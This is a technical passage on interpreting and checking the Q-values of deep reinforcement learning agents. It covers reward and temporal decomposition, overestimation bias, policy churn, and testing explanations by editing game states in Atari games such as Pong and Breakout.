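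Juozapaitis and colleagues got their most useful results from Lunar Lander, which gives a reward of 100 for a safe landing and deducts 100 for a crash. It also gives shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, for things like getting closer to the landing pad. The drQ agent landed consistently, but the parts of its Q-values showed that the shaping rewards determined nearly all its choices. Even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the short explanation consisted of speed and distance to the pad. Someone watching the landings would probably have assumed the agent was trying not to crash.

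Splitting the Q-value also revealed a training fault. The HRA agent had large positive Q-values for penalties, such as the one for high speed, even though penalties can only lower the return. The researchers traced this to the program that adjusts the network, which could push these estimates slightly above zero early in training. The learning rule then amplified the error. A single total would have hidden the wrong sign by mixing the positive and negative parts.

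The parts aren't a reliable guide to how the agent would behave if it were trained with different rewards. If fruit were worth nothing in the Pac-Man example, the total for "right" would fall to 6.5 and the total for "up" to 7.5, so "up" would rank first. But an agent trained without a reward for fruit would take different routes, which would change the other parts too. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) makes this point about its values for football players' actions. It splits each Q-value into expected future features of play, such as possession in the attacking third, and a weight for each. Changing the weights afterwards tests how sensitive the existing values are, but doesn't produce the values of a new policy.

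### An agent that expected to attack its own side

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built a simple strategy game to study how people understand an agent (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 2019). At each decision, the agent must attack whatever is in one of the map's four quadrants. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points if it or its friends are damaged. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map and keeps its current health.

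The agent had six kinds of reward, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns and cities. A separate neural network learned the Q-value for each kind. The display showed each action's six values as bars. It also offered saliency maps for every bar, made by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy.

After 30,000 training games, the agent played well and seemed never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other choice. Yet its Q-values for harm to friends were often strongly negative even for actions that attacked an enemy, a pattern Anderson and colleagues call paranoia.

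They traced it to the learning rule, an earlier version of drSARSA. The agent had made random moves throughout training, at a rate that fell from 90% to 10%, and some of these moves hit friendly units. Its Q-values included the reward it would lose in future accidents like these, although the finished agent no longer moved at random.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. If half the quadrants contain friendly units, an agent that makes 10% of its moves at random will attack a friend by accident in 5% of its decisions. With this game's γ of 0.9, and if the game never ended, the expected penalty from future accidents would be 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 0.45, times the penalty for one such attack, whatever the agent attacked now.

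A display of total Q-values would have shown only slightly lower numbers, with nothing to suggest they were wrong. Because the penalty is about the same for every action, it might not have changed the agent's choices. The separate bar for harm to friends made the problem visible. Only eight of the 124 participants mentioned it, and all eight had seen the bars.

The bars accurately showed what the networks had learned, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the agent was likely to attack its friends, or that it held back to protect them. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that lowering the share of random moves during training wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the agent has to try poor actions to learn their values. The drQ rule lets it try them without counting future random moves in the Q-values. Anyone who shows decomposed values should state which rule produced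 them.

### Influence predictors

Reward decomposition requires an agent that learns its Q-values in parts. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train extra models beside it, called influence predictors. Each model learns from the agent's experience but receives only one kind of reward, with any minus sign removed:

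U(s, a) = |r| + γ · max U(s′, a′)

This formula looks like the Bellman equation, but its values mean something different for a penalty. Suppose an agent loses a point for falling down some stairs. The predictor counts the fall as +1 and assumes that the next action will be the one that brings the fall closer. It therefore estimates how soon the agent would fall if it headed straight for the stairs. A high value means that the agent could soon fall, not that it expects to, so the resulting picture is more like a reachability map than a map of state values.

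In a small grid game, Alabdulkarim and colleagues also gave the predictors a discount factor of 0.5, while the agent's was 0.99. A danger five steps away then has a weight of 0.5⁴, or 0.06, compared with 0.96 under the agent's discount factor. The influence maps were therefore bright only near the relevant objects.

To answer a question such as "Why didn't you go down?", the program simulates the agent's route and the route the user expected. It averages each predictor's values along both routes and describes the differences in a sentence, for example that the expected route passes close to dangerous blue obstacles. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's moves better than people who got none.

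The researchers tested how well the predictors reflect the agent by subtracting the negative influences from the positive ones and choosing the action with the highest result. This matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and 83% in places where at least one influence was above 0.1. So a sentence about influences can describe the surroundings correctly without explaining why the agent made a particular move.

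The match was much closer in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, where 15 predictors tracked achievements such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. The combined predictions differed from the agent's values by 3.13% on average over nine test runs, all on the same map but with different starting points. Here the researchers trained the predictors with the same discount factor and learning method as the agent, so the predictions were closer to a true reward decomposition.

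### Splitting by time

Towers and colleagues divide the Q-value according to when the rewards should arrive. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, changes the last layer of a DQN so that it outputs a list of numbers for each action:

Q(s, a) = q₀ + q₁ + … + q₃₉ + q(rest)

q₀ is the reward expected immediately, q₁ is the discounted reward expected one step later, and so on for 40 steps. The last number covers all the reward expected after that.

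The program builds the training target for each list from the network's list one step later. With room for four separate steps, the drone's list for flying down is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. One step later, with the first coin directly ahead, the list is 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0. The program multiplies this later list by γ, moves every number one place to the right, merges the last two and puts the reward just received, 0, at the front. The result is the same as the earlier list.

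Towers and colleagues also tried training only the total, but the network didn't learn the correct timings. This fits Yau and colleagues' argument, since many different lists have the same sum.

In a plot for one frame of Space Invaders, the agent expects a reward every eight or nine steps, or a little over half a second if it makes 15 decisions a second. The first two peaks, 6 and 15 steps ahead, are narrow. The third covers steps 23 and 24, and the fourth spreads over steps 30 to 40. In Breakout, the expected rewards are about 15 steps apart, which is consistent with the ball having to travel to the wall and back between hits.

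In these two games, clipping turns every reward into 0 or 1, so the undiscounted expected reward at each step equals the probability of scoring at that step. A broad, low peak therefore means the agent is likely to score, but exactly when is uncertain. This interpretation fails if a game has rewards of several sizes, because an expected reward of 0.5 could mean a certain reward of 0.5 or a 50% chance of a reward of 1.

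Comparing the lists for two actions can explain a small action gap. In one Seaquest frame, the difference between the lists for firing and waiting has a spike in favour of firing, then a slightly later spike in favour of waiting, and stays near zero after that. As in the earlier shooting example, waiting only delays the reward slightly.

The researchers also made Grad-CAM saliency maps for individual future rewards. In a Breakout frame, the map for the next step highlighted the ball, while the map for 40 steps ahead put more weight on the bricks. A map of the whole Q-value would have mixed the two.

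If an agent scores at a steady rate and γ is 0.99, the rewards after step 40 make up 0.99⁴⁰, or about two-thirds, of the Q-value. A plot of the next 40 steps therefore needs an extra bar for this remainder, because two actions can have identical peaks but different later rewards. Each number can cover several steps to extend the plot further ahead without enlarging the network. Six groups of five steps reach as far as 30 single steps, but with less precise timing.

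The method requires retraining, so its plots explain the retrained agent, not the original. Towers and colleagues started from finished DQN agents and trained the new ones partly to imitate them. With 25 separate steps and clipped rewards, one set of new agents scored 399 in Breakout (the originals scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (up from 1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (up from 2,433). Training took about seven hours on one graphics processor. It ran about 10% slower than training the originals, at 248 steps a second instead of 274, partly because the program also had to run the original network.

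The new agents' total Q-values came close to those of the originals. This is only indirect evidence for the timings, since the individual predictions can be wrong and still add up to the right total. The researchers judged the timings by whether the plots made sense for each game. A stronger test would record when rewards arrive over many games and compare those times with the predicted peaks.

Drawing all the actions together gives a grid with one row per action and one column per future step. It looks like an action-by-frame heatmap, but every column comes from the same frame, so the horizontal axis should be labeled "seconds from now".

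### Events, and work since 2025

Explanations of this kind are still uncommon. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcome, and only 10 of them describe the outcome as reward.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that predicts events as well as rewards. For each future step, it estimates the probability of each event, such as picking up a passenger. If every event has a fixed reward, multiplying each event's probability by its reward and adding up the results gives the expected reward at that step. The display can then show which events to expect, when, and how much each contributes to the Q-value.

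One test of the method used a taxi game with limited fuel, where the taxi has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up its passenger after four or five steps and deliver them after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would refuel first and pick up the passenger at step 18 or later. A single Q-value for each case would show that having less fuel is worse, but not that having one unit less makes the taxi refuel before the pick-up.

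Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact probabilities, which they could calculate because the game is small. Typical errors were around 0.02 or less, but the largest were between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the agent chose and up to 0.78 for actions it did not choose. The researchers call the explanations reliable, which is fair for most situations. The worst errors matter most when someone asks why the agent didn't do something else, because the answer depends on predictions for an action it rarely takes.

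These predictors learn from new experience after the agent's own training has finished. They estimate what will happen if the agent keeps playing as it does now. Yau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to them because they don't extract these predictions from the Q-values.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, avoid training altogether. They give a language model, GPT-4.1, the program code that calculates the reward, and the model rewrites it so that each kind of reward comes out separately. A simulator then runs the agent forward from the chosen situation and action and records every kind of reward at every step:

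Q(s, a) = E[ sum over steps t and kinds k of γᵗ · r(t, k) ]

Kim and colleagues applied this to an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. The same procedure would work for a video game that can save and restore its state. Ruggeri and colleagues warn that following only the most likely future can hide other important outcomes, so in a game with chance events the program should average many playthroughs. Each playthrough also needs to run well past 40 steps, because stopping there would again leave out most of the return.

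The simulated parts add up to the return the agent actually gets, which may differ from the Q-value its network computed. If the parts add up to 5 and the network's Q-value is 8, they can't be used to explain that Q-value, which is probably too high.

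## Checking whether the Q-values are right

Suppose a heatmap shows a Q-value of 8 for "right", the agent goes right, and the discounted rewards that follow add up to only 5. Either the network computed 8 and its estimate was too high, or a mistake in the recording or drawing program made the heatmap show a number the network never computed.

In the second case, the heatmap still explains the move. The agent went right because 8 was the highest Q-value. But going right wasn't worth 8 in the game, and "up", with a Q-value of 7, may have been the better choice. The agent that expected to attack its own side was an example of this.

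Faithfulness is the easier of the two to check. Running the saved frames through the network again should reproduce the saved Q-values, apart from tiny rounding differences. If it doesn't, the log has probably paired the values with the wrong frames, or a random element in the network was left on. Whenever the agent didn't move at random, the logged action should also have the highest Q-value in its column. These tests don't cover the colours, which can mislead even when the numbers are correct.

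### Comparing predictions with returns

To find out whether an estimate matches what happens, one compares the Q-value of the action taken in each frame with the return that followed. The log already contains the rewards, so a program can work backwards from the end of the game:

G(t) = r(t) + γ · G(t + 1)

error(t) = Q(s, a) − G(t)

Here G(t) is the return from decision t onwards, and a positive error means the estimate was too high. The following invented example covers the last six decisions of a game, with γ = 0.9 and rewards clipped to 1.

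| Decision | Points | Clipped reward | Return | Q-value of action taken | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.56 | 1.80 | +0.24 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 1.73 | 2.00 | +0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.20 | +0.30 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | +0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | +0.30 |

At decision 2, for instance, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 0.81, or 1.73. The estimates are too high by 0.28 on average.

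The return must be calculated with the same clipping and discount factor as the agent's training. Without discounting, the return from decision 1 would be 2, and the agent would seem to have underestimated it by 0.20. With points instead of clipped rewards, the return would be about 34. If the training program treated the loss of a life as the end of the game, the return must stop there too.

Random moves also distort the comparison. Q-learning estimates the return for an agent that always takes its best-rated action after the current one, so a recording with 5% random moves will usually make correct Q-values look too high. A recording that stops before the game ends has the same effect on its last columns. Leaving out the final 460 decisions (about half a minute of play) keeps the missing part of each return to about 1% if γ = 0.99 and scoring is steady. Beyond the Rainbow's training target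 includes more than reward, so its Q-values can differ from the recorded return without being wrong.

One game isn't enough to check a Q-value if chance plays a part. An action equally likely to return 8 or 0 has a correct Q-value of 4, but in every game that value will look 4 too high or 4 too low. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, therefore averaged the error over every decision in all the completed games of a test phase. But the average error can be zero even when the agent is too optimistic in danger and too pessimistic in safety. It helps to group the columns, for example by Q-value or by whether an enemy is near, and to average within each group.

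*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) corrects a finished predictor of state values. A second model estimates how wrong the predictor is in each situation. Situations are then sorted into bins by that estimate, and every value in a bin gets the same correction. The corrected values may describe the game better, but the agent didn't use them to choose its moves, so a heatmap meant to explain those moves should show the original values.

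The check against returns covers only one cell per column, the one for the action the agent took. If the agent went right, the log contains the return after going right but not the return that going up would have produced. With nine actions, eight Q-values in every column remain unchecked, and an explanation of why the agent preferred one action to another always involves at least one of them. These values could be wrong even if those for the chosen actions agree well with the returns, because an agent that wrongly gives "up" a low value will keep avoiding it and never produce the return that would show the mistake.

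A recording with random moves provides a few extra checks. If 5% of 10,000 decisions are random, an agent with nine actions takes each one at random about 55 times. That may be enough to notice that the values for one action are badly off overall, but it is little help in checking the values in any particular frame.

### Why the values tend to be too high

Q-learning tends to overestimate Q-values because its training target contains the highest estimated Q-value in the next situation, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If three actions are all worth 10 and the network estimates them at 9.5, 10 and 10.5, the estimates are right on average, but the maximum is 10.5.

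van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, worked out the size of this effect for m actions of equal true value. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high on average by:

(m − 1) / (m + 1)

That is 0.6 for 4 actions and 0.89 for 18. They also proved that the errors don't have to be independent. Even if the errors cancel exactly across the actions, the maximum exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the average squared error. So inaccuracy from any source pushes the maximum up.

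The Bellman equation then passes the excess from each situation to the one before it. With γ = 0.99, an excess of only 0.1 at each maximum could build up over a long game to 0.1 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …), or 9.9.

If every Q-value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions, and a grid of advantages would be unaffected. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its values. But errors usually differ between situations and actions, so they can change which action has the highest Q-value.

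Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's average predictions with the discounted returns the trained agents actually obtained. The predictions were too high in all 49 Atari games they tested, by amounts that varied widely. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so large that the researchers had to plot them on a logarithmic scale, and the agents' scores fell as the estimates rose sharply.

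Their remedy, Double DQN, makes a small change to the training target. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, which it uses to calculate targets and refreshes every 10,000 steps. The two targets are:

DQN: r + γ · max Q_old(s′, a′)

Double DQN: r + γ · Q_old(s′, a\*)

Here a\* is the action that the current network, not the old copy, rates highest. If the current network overrates an action by chance, the old copy may not, so the target is less likely to include the error. Double DQN's predictions came much closer to its returns, and it also played better. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, and the score in Asterix from 70% to 180%.

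But the old copy is a recent version of the same network, so the two share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado measured Double DQN on 57 games and found that its values were still too high in every game except Montezuma's Revenge.

Overestimation is hard to see in a heatmap, because a grid that is too bright everywhere looks like a grid from a good position. Plotting the actual return as a second curve beside the state value makes it visible. In the example above, the state value would stay about 0.3 above the return until the end of the game.

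### Gaps smaller than the error

An error of 0.28 is small relative to a Q-value of 15, but it is seven times the average action gap on Seaquest, which was only 0.04. The error can change which action ranks highest only if it differs between the two best actions. If both Q-values are too high by 0.28, the gap between them is still correct. If one is too high by 0.28 and the other by 0.20, the 0.08 difference is enough to reverse their order. The check against returns can't distinguish these cases because it covers only the action taken.

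A small gap usually means that a single wrong choice loses little reward, but repeating the error frame after frame can lose much more. In the shooting example at the start, firing was worth only 0.007 more than waiting, yet an agent that overrated waiting by 0.01 at every step would wait forever and lose the whole reward. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar case, in which an agent can eat cake at every step, at some risk of ending up in a bad state. The Q-value of eating is calculated as if the agent eats once and then abstains, so it understates the loss from eating every time.

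They widened the gaps by changing the training rule. One version, advantage learning, subtracts an extra amount from the target of each action:

new target = usual target − α · (V(s) − Q(s, a))

The subtraction is zero for the best-rated action and grows the further an action is rated below it. The researchers ran the networks on the same recorded game of Space Invaders. The new rules produced much larger gaps than DQN, and lower, more realistic state values. The researchers suggest that these results are connected, because the upward bias is strongest when Q-values are close together. Over 60 games, advantage learning scored significantly better than DQN in 37 and worse in one.

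The rule changes what a heatmap for such an agent shows. If training converges exactly, the rule multiplies the true gaps between the best action and the others by 1/(1 − α), so with α = 0.9 a gap of 0.04 becomes 0.4. The best action keeps its correct value, but the other values no longer estimate the return, and the heatmap makes every alternative look worse than it is.

### Policy churn

Small gaps also make the greedy action unstable during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues compared each network with a copy one learning update older, using situations from the agent's stored experience. The greedy action differed in about 9% of situations for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. When they asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of situations, the median answer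 was 1,000.

The agent's greedy action kept changing at a rate of about 5% per update late in training, even when its performance had stopped changing. Over a full training run of ten million updates, an agent like DQN changes its greedy action about a million times in each situation, on average. It can still play well because many of those choices make little difference to the result. Most of the changes were between actions that do different things, so buttons with the same effect don't explain them.

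Schaul and colleagues attribute churn to noisy learning in a network where every update can affect every situation. When they replaced the deep network with a simple linear model partway through training, churn dropped sharply, while holding the data or the training targets steady made little difference. Advantage learning also reduced churn, which is consistent with its larger gaps between action values. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how changes in the values and the policy feed into each other and bias later updates.

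With churn of 5% to 10%, one more update could change which action is outlined in 10 to 20 columns of a 200-column heatmap. "The agent preferred up" may therefore be true only of the saved version of the network that produced the heatmap. Running the same recorded frames through several versions saved close together will show which columns are affected.

### Actions and situations the agent seldom met

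Q-learning directly corrects only the Q-value of the action the agent took. The other values in that situation change as a side effect of updates to the network. DQN's random moves fall to 10% of decisions during training, so in a game with 18 actions, one that never has the highest Q-value is chosen about once in 180 decisions. In the tuned version of Double DQN, with 1% random moves, it is chosen about once in 1,800, or every two minutes of play. Policy churn adds some variety, but Schaul and colleagues expect it to favour actions whose values are already close to the best. The lowest Q-values are therefore likely to be based on the least evidence.

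The clearest measurements concern unfamiliar situations. Witty and colleagues compared their Amidar agent's state values with the returns that followed. In ordinary games the errors were small, and the values were too high about as often as too low. The researchers then had the agent take over from a human player, from another agent, or after 10 or 20 random moves. They also started it in altered versions of the game that it could never have reached by playing. The agent's values were too high in all these cases. Marking just one line as already travelled could cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, and in some altered games it mostly stood still.

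A heatmap doesn't show this, since the colours for an unfamiliar situation can be as bright as any others. Witty and colleagues found that the agent did worst in situations where the activity in its network's last layer was far from anything in its training data. A display could calculate that distance for each column and mark the unusual ones. For actions, the simplest aid is a count beside each row of how often the agent chose that action in the recording. A row for an action chosen only ten times in 10,000 decisions is a poor basis for an explanation.

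Changing how agents are trained can also help. Agents that began each training game with 50 random moves earned almost twice as much reward as the standard agent, both when they took over from human players and when they played the altered games.

### Different situations with the same frames

A network has to give the same Q-values to any two situations that produce the same input. Suppose a hidden timer determines whether a door is about to open. If the return is 10 when it opens and 2 when it doesn't, and both cases are equally common, the network will learn a value of about 6, which is wrong every time. The usual check of average error would miss this because the errors cancel out.

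A plot of the individual errors would show two clusters, one near +4 and one near −4. An agent that predicts a range of returns may produce two peaks, as C51 did in Pong. Bellemare and colleagues call this state aliasing and note that it makes even a deterministic game look random to the agent. More training won't remove the error, because the agent needs more information, such as a longer stack of frames or a memory.

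### Error bands and blank cells

Training the same kind of agent several times can show how much its Q-values depend on chance. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained six agents per method from different random starting points. They plotted the median, with a band around it from the average of the two lowest values to the average of the two highest.

The same procedure works for a heatmap if all the networks receive the same recorded frames. The table below shows invented values for one frame. The first agent's Q-values are those of frame A in the earlier colour example.

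| Training run | Up | Stay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 | 20.0 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 18.7 | 18.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 21.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 19.6 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 20.5 | +0.3 |
| 6 | 19.9 | 19.8 | +0.1 |

The band for "up" runs from 19.1 to 21.1, but the band for the gap between "up" and "stay" runs only from −0.1 to 0.25. Networks that give the whole position a high value give both actions high values, so most of the variation cancels in the subtraction. The band should therefore be computed from each run's gap. Checking whether the separate bands for "up" and "stay" overlap would dismiss many differences that have the same sign in all six runs.

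Here the band for the gap includes zero, so the runs differ on which action has the higher Q-value. The two cells should get the same neutral colour, with the outline still marking the action the agent took. In a frame where the gap is 1.6 and is above 1 in every run, the cells can keep their colours. If training six agents takes too much compute, several saved versions of one agent can provide a band, but it reflects only how much the gap varies within that one run.

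Part of a band's width may reflect real differences in how the agents play, because each Q-value estimates the return if its own agent keeps playing. A narrow band also doesn't mean the values are right, because all six networks could overestimate by the same amount, as DQN's record over 49 games suggests they would. The bands therefore don't replace the check against returns.

Some agents contain an ensemble, a group of Q-value estimates combined during training. According to *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), the bias of one such method, Averaged Q-learning, is inversely proportional to the number of Q-functions it averages, so averaging five would give a fifth of the bias of using one. In *Ensemble Elastic DQN*, Ly, Dazeley and colleagues (2025) use the ensemble's average for one-step targets and its lowest estimate for longer ones, to curb extreme overestimates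 without making every update conservative. An ensemble can also provide an error band, though it may be too narrow if the members share layers or training data.

### How far newer agents reduce the errors

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan and colleagues separated the choice of the next action from its evaluation more fully than Double DQN does. Their agent has two sets of Q-values and uses each set to evaluate the actions chosen by the other. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of 57 games and scored higher in 47. When the two sets had separate networks instead of shared layers, the values fell further, often becoming underestimates, and the agent played somewhat worse. More accurate values don't always lead to better play. The agent acts on the average of its two sets of Q-values, so a heatmap should show that average.

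Nagarajan and colleagues presented the mean-expansion layer in 2026. The network first outputs one small number per action, and the layer adds a multiple of their mean to each. With outputs of 3 and 1 and a multiple of 2, the Q-values are 7 and 5. Each update therefore shifts the Q-values of all the actions in a situation together, and the network can use more of its capacity for the differences between them. An agent with this layer overestimated less than plain DQN in all 57 games, and in the large majority it also had a wider action gap relative to the size of its Q-values. The researchers can't yet fully explain either result, and they didn't compare the agent with Double DQN.

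Clark and colleagues found that Beyond the Rainbow, which also has relatively wide action gaps, performs well when the picture is noisy. Overestimation remains a problem for QMIX, which combines the Q-values of cooperating agents into one value for the whole team. *QSIM* (2026) found that QMIX's error kept growing during training on several StarCraft maps. Replacing the maximum in QMIX's target with an average weighted towards similar actions brought the values closer to the actual returns.

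These measurements of overestimation compare predictions with the returns that followed, so they cover only the actions the agents took. Wider gaps between Q-values make the choice of greedy action less sensitive to small errors, but nobody in these studies checked whether the rejected actions would have earned as little as their Q-values predicted.

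## Testing an explanation by changing the game

A researcher who can save and restore the game can check the Q-value of a rejected action by returning to the same frame, forcing that action and letting the agent play on. The researcher can also change the game to test an explanation of why a value is high or low. If an enemy supposedly caused a Q-value to fall, moving the enemy away should raise it again.

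### Turning a story into a claim

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test such explanations. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These contained 46 claims, and in all of them the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on. Forty claims (87%) also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three (7%) came with further evidence.

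Two of those three come from work by Annasamy and Sycara on deep Q-networks. They suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the path it had followed in training. The agent kept to its old path and left the pellet uneaten. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of invaders upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as before, and failed to clear them.

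Many of the other claims are hard to test. For example, Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could disprove a "misunderstanding". The claim could be tested if it were restated as a prediction that swapping the diver for an enemy leaves the Q-value of firing about the same.

They recommend writing every claim in a fixed form:

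{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

For Breakout, this becomes: the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, resulting in it moving the paddle to hit the ball towards that tunnel. A similar form works for Q-values, with a number in place of the brightness:

Q({action}) is {amount} below Q({other action}) because of {feature of the game}, so {a change to that feature} will {raise or lower} the difference

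### Moving a tunnel, a score and some enemies

Atrey and colleagues ran their experiments in *Toybox* (2019), a set of remakes of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a game at any point, export its state, edit it and resume. The game then draws the new frames itself, so the picture always matches the state.

They distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion, such as blurring a patch, changes the pixels but not the game itself. A semantics-preserving change alters the game but keeps the concept being tested. For example, a wall with a tunnel still has a tunnel after it is mirrored. A "fat-hand" change alters the concept too. For example, teleporting the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

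In the Breakout experiment, the saliency map was bright around a tunnel in the wall. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about equally bright wherever it was. But its saliency weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still didn't carry over. Mirroring the whole scene also changed the pattern. The brightness therefore depended partly on where the tunnel was.

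This is good evidence against reading the map as a sign of aiming. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims, because the researchers measured saliency and didn't count how often the ball entered the moved tunnels.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was on its usual route. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways:

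- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

Over the first 1,000 steps, the agent's reward fell by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For maps made by removing objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The lost reward suggests that the agent depended on the score, as the map implied, but the map didn't show which changes would do harm.

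The last experiment tested the idea that enemies become more salient as they approach, which would help the agent avoid them. With the object-removal maps, moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. The blurring maps, in the appendix, show why observing ordinary play isn't enough to test the idea. In ordinary play, all five enemies were slightly more salient when they were near, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction.

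### Which objections apply to Q-values

Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps of an actor-critic agent, so their results don't directly concern displays of Q-values, but confounding is a problem there too. In the published Breakout example, the state value rises as the ball is about to break through the wall, but the ball's position and the number of bricks left have also changed. Mirroring the wall, ball and paddle would be a fair test of whether the network recognises tunnels in general. If it does, the value should stay about the same.

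Explanations of Q-values can also be unfalsifiable. If every row of a heatmap darkens and someone concludes that the agent "panicked", no experiment can show that it didn't.

An ordinary action-by-frame heatmap shows values that the network computes from real frames, so the objection that saliency methods produce unnatural pictures is relevant only when a researcher edits those frames.

A greedy agent also cannot behave differently in a frame while its Q-values stay the same, since the Q-values determine its action. In Amidar, by contrast, play differed considerably even when the saliency maps were similar. A Q-value of 0.5 is also a forecast of reward that can be checked by playing on, whereas a saliency score of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any event in the game.

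### A procedure for Q-value claims

1. Write down the prediction, its expected size and the result that would count against it.
2. Go back to a saved state a few decisions before the frame, change one thing, and replay the recorded actions until the network's input contains only new frames.
3. Run the network on the new frames and compare the Q-values with the originals.
4. Restore the original frame, force the rejected action for one decision, let the agent play on greedily, and calculate the return. Do the same for the action the agent chose.
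5. Repeat this for many frames, selected by a rule fixed in advance, and report the failures along with the successes.

Step 4 should use the rewards that actually follow, rather than the agent's value estimate for the state it reaches after one decision. A forced action can lead to a state the agent rarely visits, where its estimates may be too high. Witty and colleagues found such overestimates after random moves in Amidar.

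The forced action must also reach the game. If the software is set to ignore some of the agent's actions at random, the researcher should switch that setting off for the forced decision, or leave out the runs in which the software ignored the forced action.

### Working through the Pong example

In the published Pong frame, "down" has a Q-value of −0.9 while "up" stays high. The obvious explanation is that moving down makes the paddle miss the ball. With γ = 0.99, a guaranteed loss of the point 10 or 11 decisions later has a value of −0.9, so forcing the agent to press "down" once should make it lose the point about 0.7 seconds later.

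If the paddle recovers and returns the ball, the forecast of −0.9 was wrong. Holding "down" for a full second would test a different claim, because the Q-value applies to only one decision.

One frame is weak evidence, so in this invented example a researcher selects 200 frames in which "down" is rated far below "up". Every frame has the published values of −0.9 for "down" and 0.7 for "up". The return is −0.9 for a lost point and 0.7 for a won point, with later points left out.

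| Forced action | Q-value | Points lost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.7 | 20 of 200 | 0.54 |
| Down | −0.9 | 170 of 200 | −0.66 |

The explanation holds in most frames, but the actions differ by 1.2 rather than the predicted 1.6. In 30 frames, "down" didn't lose the point. Those frames belong in the report, and looking at them might reveal a pattern, such as a slower ball.

The next test is to move the ball. If the paddle now has to move down to reach it, "down" should have the higher Q-value. If the ball is travelling towards the opponent instead, the two values should be nearly equal.

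*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a misleading correlation in Pong. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. An agent can therefore use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. Importance maps for the agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agents did no better than random play.

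In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) left the Pong opponent visible but made it stand still whenever the ball was coming towards the agent. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. A DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, and C51's from 5 to −13. IMPALA, an actor-critic agent, fell only from 9 to 6, so agents don't inevitably depend on the opponent. Human players tended to do better in this version, which suggests it isn't harder.

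Testing a Q-value claim this way means moving the ball and the opponent's paddle separately. The table shows what should happen to the low value of "down" if the network relies on only one of them.

| Change | Network relies on the ball | Network relies on the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Move only the ball | "Down" recovers | "Down" stays low |
| Move only the opponent's paddle | "Down" stays low | "Down" recovers |
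| Move both together | "Down" recovers | "Down" recovers |

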